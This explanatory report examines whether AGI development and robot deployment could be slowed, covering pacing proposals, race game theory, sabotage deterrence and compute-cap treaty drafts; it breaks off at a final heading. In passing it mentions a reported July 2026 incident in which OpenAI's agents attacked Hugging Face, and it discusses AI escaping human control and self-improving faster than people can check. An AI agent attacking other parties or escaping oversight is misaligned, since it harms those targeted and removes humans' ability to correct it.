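# The feasibility of slowing AGI development and limiting mass robot deployment

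## What would be slowed, and what "feasible" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, the kind a person can do at a desk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others are trying to build it. Since 2023, a growing number of people, many of them employees of those companies, have asked for development to slow down. A smaller discussion concerns whether governments should limit the deployment of robots that AGI could operate. Both proposals raise the practical question of whether anyone could carry them out, through international agreement, law or the companies' own restraint.

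Definitions of AGI vary a little. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) requires that the AI do the work humans can do, and at a competitive price. In August 2026 he judged that current systems were not close to that standard, partly because he had tried and failed to automate his own job. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive work. In 2026 US officials also use the word for AI in general, which causes confusion. When Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, the progressive news site Common Dreams clarified that he did not mean the word in President Trump's sense (*Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*).

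Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, make a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total is the model's training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers also use compute for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks limiting compute is a promising way to restrain development because the chips come from a very specific supply chain. A limit on compute slows progress but does not stop it, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve.

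Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. This idea drives much of the present urgency, because better AI would do the research faster and the process could become too fast for anyone to check. Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes AI that assists human engineers from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

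Most late-2026 figures on the pace of AI development come from the companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code. In September, it used its own models to rate its AI research work and classified 26 percent as led by Claude under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an outside measure that combines benchmark scores, puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Epoch estimates that the trend has been 14 points a year since September 2024. The latest models are close to that trend, so the index shows little sign of a sudden acceleration over the summer.

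### From AGI to robots

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a roughly human body plan, on legs or wheels. Sexton (2025) observed in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that useful robots need spatial reasoning and physical dexterity, which language models did not supply, and that robotics was developing more gradually than chatbots. Binder thinks AGI would supply these skills almost by definition. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so an AI that can do every remote job has the skills to run a machine. He regards the bodies as the easy part. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

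Robot bodies also look cheap. A humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot does useful work all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours a week, payback would take 25 weeks, excluding electricity and repairs, which is still quick for industrial equipment.

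Besides supplying cheap labour, robots could build more robots, along with the factories and computer chips that robots need. The research organisation Forethought described this feedback loop in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and Binder has since tried to measure it. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds, to compute the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if it made all its own inputs, including its workers. At that rate, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy could reinvest far more. Even if it reinvested only half its output,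 it would double every 20 months.

The calculation assumes that AGI exists and that automation is already complete, and it does not consider whether anyone would permit the construction. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, with robot production rising from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. He also concedes that some tasks may prove hard to automate. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about twentyfold before it needed more workers.

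If the argument is even roughly right, slowing AGI would also hold back robots, at least those that can take on any job. Limiting robots alone would leave desk work open to automation, along with a good deal of physical work. In the first stage described in *The Industrial Explosion*, AI directs human labourers, which Forethought's researchers think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A limit on humanoids in particular would not cover most of the automated workforce Binder has in mind, which consists largely of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the one for industrial dominance.

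Most proposals for a slowdown nevertheless leave robots out. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", but does not mention machines in the physical world. The five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November concern models and the companies that train them, according to Diario TI's summary.

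### What each restriction forbids

Five kinds of restriction come up repeatedly, and people often argue past each other because they have different ones in mind.

| Restriction | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Raising capabilities faster than safety work can follow; training continues | No set date; the permitted pace changes with the evidence |
| Pause | A defined activity, such as training models above a set size | On a date, or after a stated event |
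| Compute cap | Training a model, or running a chip cluster, above a legal size | When the authority lifts the limit |
| Ban | Building a class of system at all, such as superintelligence | Never, or only when stated conditions hold |
| Deployment cap | Putting more than a set number of robots to use in a place, sector or period | When the period runs out or the authority raises the number |

Actual proposals mix bans and pauses. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The pause could last for months or indefinitely, depending on whether and when Congress acts.

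The same rule can slow development or pause it, depending on where the threshold is set. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving customers. Companies could still do some work on new capabilities if that share were 70 percent, with another 25 percent for safety research they must publish, but a 100 percent minimum would amount to a pause. The group also offers the option of a mandatory waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one, and its best guess for the length is nine months. Amodei also wants a waiting period, but his would start at 60 to 90 days, with possible extensions by a qualified agency and an exception for safety work. Diario TI reports that he prefers limits tied to measured capability over compute caps, but he gives no values for those limits.

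### Three routes

Companies can restrain themselves. A company whose capabilities are ahead of its rivals' can spend the time this lead gives it on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." It needs nobody's permission to do this, but it can do so only until the lead runs out. A company can also drop out of the race altogether, but the companies that remain will still create the danger.

Domestic law binds all the companies in one country. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some pacing today with little set-up time, and that China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic law than about international action, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense".

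The last route is international agreement, where no body has the enforcement powers of a state. Other dangerous technologies do have treaties and inspectorates, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The routes can also be combined, since a country might pass a law first and an agreement might later extend it to other countries.

### Four tests of feasibility

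"Feasible" gets tangled up with "desirable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives as one reason that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this reason appears to concern a pause in which China takes no part, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included all relevant parties. It is a fair request, because the two cases fail, if they fail, for different reasons. Four questions help to keep such reasons apart:

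1. Can anyone check compliance?
2. Will the necessary actors agree?
3. Will the arrangement last under competition?
4. Does it buy time that is useful?

How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what the rule measures. An auditor with access can find out what share of a company's chips serves customers. Telling safety research from capabilities research is much harder, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could do it reliably. It therefore calls for companies to publish their research, since competitors could use any capability gains they published. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access to an AI company.

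Depending on the route, a slowdown requires agreement from one company, one legislature, or at least the United States and China. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Carlsmith names political will as the first bottleneck and adds that an actor who does not believe in the danger may refuse to join a slowdown even if everyone else has.

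Agreements can also break down over time, because signatories may cheat in secret or leave after a change of government. Carlsmith expects a strict halt to be hard to sustain for decades. Binder argues that if one US state drives robots out through regulation, the build-out will move to a neighboring state, and that any country that allowed robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

The value of a slowdown also depends on how the extra time is used and when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project warns that a constant limit on research compute produces most of its delay early, whereas extra time is worth more later,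 when stronger AI can help with the safety work.

Waiting also has a downside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive now. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, some of them lose that chance with each year of delay, so a slowdown is worthwhile only while the danger falls fast enough to compensate. About 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, he estimates, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds that quite easy to believe for some years of delay and less so for decades. Bostrom supports a delay of a few years at most once developers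 have the most advanced systems they can make safe. The disagreement depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

For robots, the time would serve a different purpose. Binder worries that a state has less reason to listen to its citizens if it doesn't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. Citizens would find it easier to win any safeguards against this while the state still needs them in both roles.

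### Who wants what

Supporters of a ban think no company should build a system that people cannot control, and that slowing down merely postpones the moment. "You hit the brakes," as Sanders puts it. Their best argument concerns ignorance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say, in Common Dreams' account, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would put an official stamp on continued risk. (Their own organisation had proposed a regime of outside risk assessments in August, while warning that it might be difficult to execute competently.)

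Those who favour pacing AI development want its benefits but fear its speed. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the acceleration he sees in AI research and to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI now accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told reporters that Amodei's waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

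Opponents of any slowdown can argue that it would delay cures and growth, and that rivals might not wait. Some also distrust the people calling for one. The commentary site Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), argues that Amodei's rules would hand control of the whole industry to auditors with ties to Anthropic. His proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which answers part of the complaint but does not settle who would choose the auditors.

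## What models of racing predict

People who think a slowdown would fail usually argue that a developer that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, so each keeps going even if all of them would rather stop. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this reasoning and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as having made the case in 2024. Researchers have modeled the argument mathematically since at least 2013, and their models differ on when it holds.

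In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In AI development, cooperating means slowing down and defecting means racing. Rivals in this dilemma will race unless something outside the game, such as an enforceable treaty, changes what they stand to gain.

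The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each goes for the stag if they expect the other to help, and for a hare otherwise. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. To cooperate, the hunters therefore need confidence in each other more than enforcement.

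Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the US policy institute RAND, argue in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that two countries could face the dilemma. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline strategy and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk, and exactly one country builds AGI. When being first is worth more than the perceived risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that every state races. This is unsurprising, because the paper defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a catastrophe does not lower security in its model.

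### A worked example

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or go slowly. Each gets a payoff of 5 if both make the same choice, because neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each developer's payoff, whoever causes it.

With no risk of catastrophe, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 rather than 5 if the rival paces, and 5 rather than 1 if the rival races. If racing adds risk, each percentage point lowers each developer's expected payoff by 1, because a catastrophe would lower it by 100. Racing against a pacing rival gains a developer 3, so mutual pacing is stable once a lone racer adds at least 3 percentage points of risk. Pacing against a racing rival loses a developer 4, so racing remains the best reply until the second racer adds 4 points of its own.

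| Risk added by first racer | Further risk added by second | Each, if both pace | Lone racer / its rival | Each, if both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | 5 | 6 / −1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| 10 points | 2 points | 5 | −2 / −9 | −7 | Stag hunt: both pace or both race |
| 10 points | 10 points | 5 | −2 / −9 | −15 | Both pace |
| 2 points | 10 points | 5 | 6 / −1 | −7 | "Chicken": one races, the other gives way |

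A developer's decision depends on how much risk it would add, which can be much smaller than the total risk. In the stag hunt row, a developer whose rival is already racing expects −7 if it races and −9 if it holds back, so it races. A developer can therefore think AI is likely to end in disaster and still have a selfish reason to build it.

How much trust the stag hunt requires also depends on the size of the added risks. With added risks of 10 and 2 points, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 22 percent likely to pace. With added risks of 4 points and 1 point, the threshold is 75 percent.

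The developers may also disagree about the danger. One that believes racing adds no risk will race whatever its rival does, and it gains nothing from an agreement because it expects a payoff of 5 with or without one. A rival that holds the stag hunt beliefs will then race too, so a single sceptic is enough to undo the cooperative outcome. Evidence that changed the sceptic's mind could restore it.

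### Why AI may not be an arms race

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, argued in 2022 that AI need not be an arms race. In a textbook arms race, a country gains from building more weapons whether or not its opponent does. But an AI that escapes control also harms the country that built it.

Carlsmith builds on her analysis with an example. Suppose you face a 50 percent chance of extinction if you build superintelligence first and 60 percent if your rival does. If the rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and you would prefer to be in charge afterwards. But if the risk falls to 10 percent when neither of you rushes, then rushing against a rival who is holding back would add 40 points of extinction risk, and being in charge may not be worth that. Carlsmith objects to assuming the worst game from the start, because two sides that each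 declare the other certain to defect can lead each other to do so. He does not claim that real incentives favour restraint. His example depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which in turn depends on extra time making AI safer.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about governments in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state might race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and because it puts survival first. They argue that these same assumptions imply that a race makes both loss of control and war between great powers more likely. They call this a "trust dilemma".

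In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either race or pause, to find how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest made them stop. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, while one that wins after pausing has none. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe against it.

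In one example, two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, and cutting corners against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The model's formulas then imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If cutting corners raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

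A government that took extinction seriously might well put the cost above 9. However, the "pause" in this model is unusually attractive because somebody still builds superintelligence, without danger or losses from delay. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### More rivals, and what they know

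In the oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), every team must race and chooses only its level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

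A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts precautions until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of causing a disaster if it wins. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

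For maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it is less likely to bear the consequences of its own recklessness. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk in this model, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival does so to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the two-team risks from 33 and 42 percent to 19 and 23 percent.

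Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this picture, finding that falling behind led players to develop less safely. In each round of the game, players earn 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Mutual safety earns more over the whole race only if the private risk that unsafe players accumulate can exceed about 13 percent. Companies may behave differently from players in a stylised game because they have lawyers, customers and reputations to think about.

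In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams' knowledge of each other's progress can make a race more dangerous, which is a problem for proposals to put outside inspectors in AI companies. But each team in that model makes a single choice and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

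Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits at 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent, while safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the formulas give two cutoffs for that risk, 5 and 10 percent. Below 5 percent, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, they may settle into either pacing or racing. Above 10 percent, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not. If both effects on profit were five times as large, the cutoffs would rise to 25 and 50 percent. In a booming market, then, the technology has to be very dangerous before self-interest alone restrains anyone. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

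In this model, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and both then advance at the speed of safety research. The leader waits only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing, which is a reason to start pacing development early.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing continues only if the rival can react quickly, but at high risk it continues however long the delay. The useful information in this model is about what a rival is doing, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* considers information about how strong it is. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without telling competitors how good its models are.

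### The price of waiting

In the worked example, each developer's payoff was 5 whether both paced or both raced, but pacing also delays any benefits from AI. If the delay lowers each developer's payoff by 2, mutual pacing yields 3, and racing alone must add 5 points of catastrophe risk, instead of 3, before pacing is stable.

Bostrom's argument for only a short delay can hold even if superintelligence initially has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone alive. He uses a yearly death risk of 2.5 percent because he assumes people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this risk is too high and uses a lower figure. To justify the same delay, safety research would have to reduce the danger roughly three times as fast with Bostrom's figure as with Carlsmith's.

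Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, which favours waiting longer, but he adds that the balance can change during a slowdown. Existing AI tools might make the world safer in the meantime, or they might help more people make biological weapons. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who would continue a pause until someone proves that AI is safe, because the remaining AI risk may be smaller than the other risks people face while they wait.

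In practice, he thinks international restraint might last a few years. One obstacle is deciding when development may resume. Within one country, a neutral regulator can read a company's confidential safety case, as aviation regulators do when they certify aircraft. Internationally, the United States might have to show its most valuable methods to a body with Chinese staff, and any leak could speed up a secret project. Countries could avoid this by stopping altogether with no approval process, but then they would have no agreed way to use the safety research the pause was meant to allow.

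Another difficulty is that states could obey a limit on chips and still race to improve algorithms, which are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith also worries that enforcement would concentrate power in one country or a single international project, and that democracies could lose whatever lead they have. He still supports serious efforts at restraint, partly because he expects political will to change as AI affects people's lives more directly.

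### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Restraint might also come from fear of attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang argue that a state rushing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds. Losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, while a state that kept control may be able to dominate its rivals.

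Rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project first. They could secretly degrade its training runs, attack its computers or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and they think it already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

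With this threat added to the worked example, a rival has some chance of foiling a lone racer, which would then get 1 instead of 8. If that chance is above 43 percent, racing alone yields less on average than the 5 from mutual pacing, even if neither side fears a catastrophe. Deterrence could therefore restrain a government that dismisses the danger from AI itself, which trust alone cannot do.

The threat also has to be believable. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

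Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would slow both sides. They worry, however, that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable. Carlsmith shares this doubt because the arrangement works only while defences are poor, but he likes that it could arise without a negotiated agreement. He also thinks it could back up a treaty, with countries deliberately building approved data centres where others could strike them if the agreement broke down. Any such strike would risk war between great powers. States would also have to notice a dangerous project in time, and a better algorithm is much harder to detect than a new data centre.

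### Payoffs and players

All these results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose. Nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth or how much risk one more racer adds, and surveys that ask researchers about the total risk from AI don't measure that added risk. In the worked example, a difference of one or two percentage points is enough to turn a dilemma into a stag hunt. The results also depend on which dangers the model includes. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a race model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

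The models also simplify the players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what their companies do and that both countries see the same risks and benefits. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state consists of many people playing their own games. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that helps during the current term to one that serves the country over decades. Companies have similar divisions, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed.

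## How a limit on training compute would work and how long it would hold

Any slowdown needs a rule that developers can follow and outsiders can check. Most proposals limit training compute, because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance. By contrast, nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that compute is only a proxy for danger, but still prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities, which miss any failure that nobody thought to test for.

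Training compute also depends on chips that few companies can make. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. That process needs a lithography machine that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory market. Governments could watch those few suppliers, and a country would struggle to rebuild the supply chain in secret.

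### The most detailed draft

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues (2026) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to postpone superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

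The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the paper places near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The inspectors see all the code and data and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The coalition could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considers safe.

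A second rule covers the chips. Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as the unit of measurement, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. The two limits fit together because a small cluster takes too long to do much harm:

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
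|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this size | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited above this size | 2 years | Under 3 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4) | Prohibited | 1,000 years | About 2 months |

These times assume the chips run at half their peak speed, using a fast 8-bit number format. A large data centre could exceed the training limit in an afternoon, so the agreement depends on inspectors knowing what the chips in such centres are doing.

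Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in service, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025 and anyone can download some of them. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one.

An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and a co-author has the same 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling but is stricter about existing models, because it bans possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. Regulation would start at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. Members would review the ceiling at least once a year, since they expect better algorithms to make it too high. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not ban research into it, so members would have to compensate for better algorithms almost entirely by lowering the compute limits.

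MIRI's version would also have to lower its thresholds. The body's director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by withholding approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a 15-member council change thresholds by majority vote. Ten members would be elected, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. The limit would be easier to update, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted on a matter both regard as central to their security.

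### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They propose six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs.
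3. The two governments negotiate the limits and try out ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect, and members have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.
5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. Superintelligence goes ahead under continuing supervision.

The first two stages would be useful even to a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous, because they would reduce the chance that either side mistakes a new AI project for preparation for an attack. But they would not slow development. The stages have no dates, and with each year spent on the early ones, there would be more chips to find and better algorithms to contain.

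The proposal also has major drawbacks, most of which it acknowledges. It would stop the development of more capable general-purpose models, restrict scientific research and put foreign inspectors inside private data centres. Leaving chips in service preserves their commercial value but means a government could break the agreement and train a dangerous model quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The proposal takes the more permissive approach on the view that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. It describes its thresholds as best guesses.

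Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. In mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree, and the 2026 version of the paper says this had not changed. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough reason to. Smaller coalitions would gain less time. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

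### How a fixed limit wears out

A fixed compute limit restricts training less as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after *t* years is equivalent to 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP at the original efficiency. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows. A run at the limit would therefore match Grok 4 when *g*ᵗ = 500, or after *t* = ln 500 / ln *g* years.

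The same arithmetic applies to the cluster rule. Once efficiency has risen sixteenfold, a single H100 can do what 16 did at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until capped training matches Grok 4 | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The figure of 3 comes from a study of past progress in language models by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), and Scher and colleagues also use it. The higher rates are illustrative. But progress can come in bursts. Ho's team estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Catching up with a known result can also be faster than average progress, because latecomers can copy methods or train on a stronger model's answers.

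This calculation counts from when Grok 4's methods were current, so a limit that took effect at the end of 2026 would already have lost about a year and a half. That would leave roughly four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and almost nothing at 60×. But Grok 4 is not AGI, and stronger models already exist. If the dangerous level required ten times as much compute as Grok 4, at the same efficiency, the limit would last another 2.1 years at 3× but less than seven months at 60×. Lowering the ceiling tenfold would add the same amount of time. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters more than the exact ceiling.

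Regulators could lower the ceiling every year to keep up with more efficient training. To decide by how much, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They would leave a wide margin because such tests are imprecise. Each reduction would make the rule harder to enforce. If the ceiling fell threefold each year, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would have to look for single chips within three years. Scher and colleagues conclude that any verification regime short of a draconian one would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

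For this reason their draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better general-purpose training methods, alternatives to machine learning, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them, and training across many scattered computers, which would let people avoid the cluster rule. An international body would decide whether to ban each kind of restricted work or allow it under supervision. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

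Under the formula, these restrictions would have to hold efficiency growth to about 36 percent a year to keep capped training below Grok 4 for 20 years, compared with the 200 percent implied by a rate of 3×. Even a partly effective ban that cut the rate from 3× to 1.5× would extend the 5.7 years to about 15. Nobody knows whether governments could achieve that when the knowledge is already widespread and the experiments fit on small clusters.

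It would also severely restrict speech. The closest American precedent in the draft is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped the case.

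### Would a pause end in a jump?

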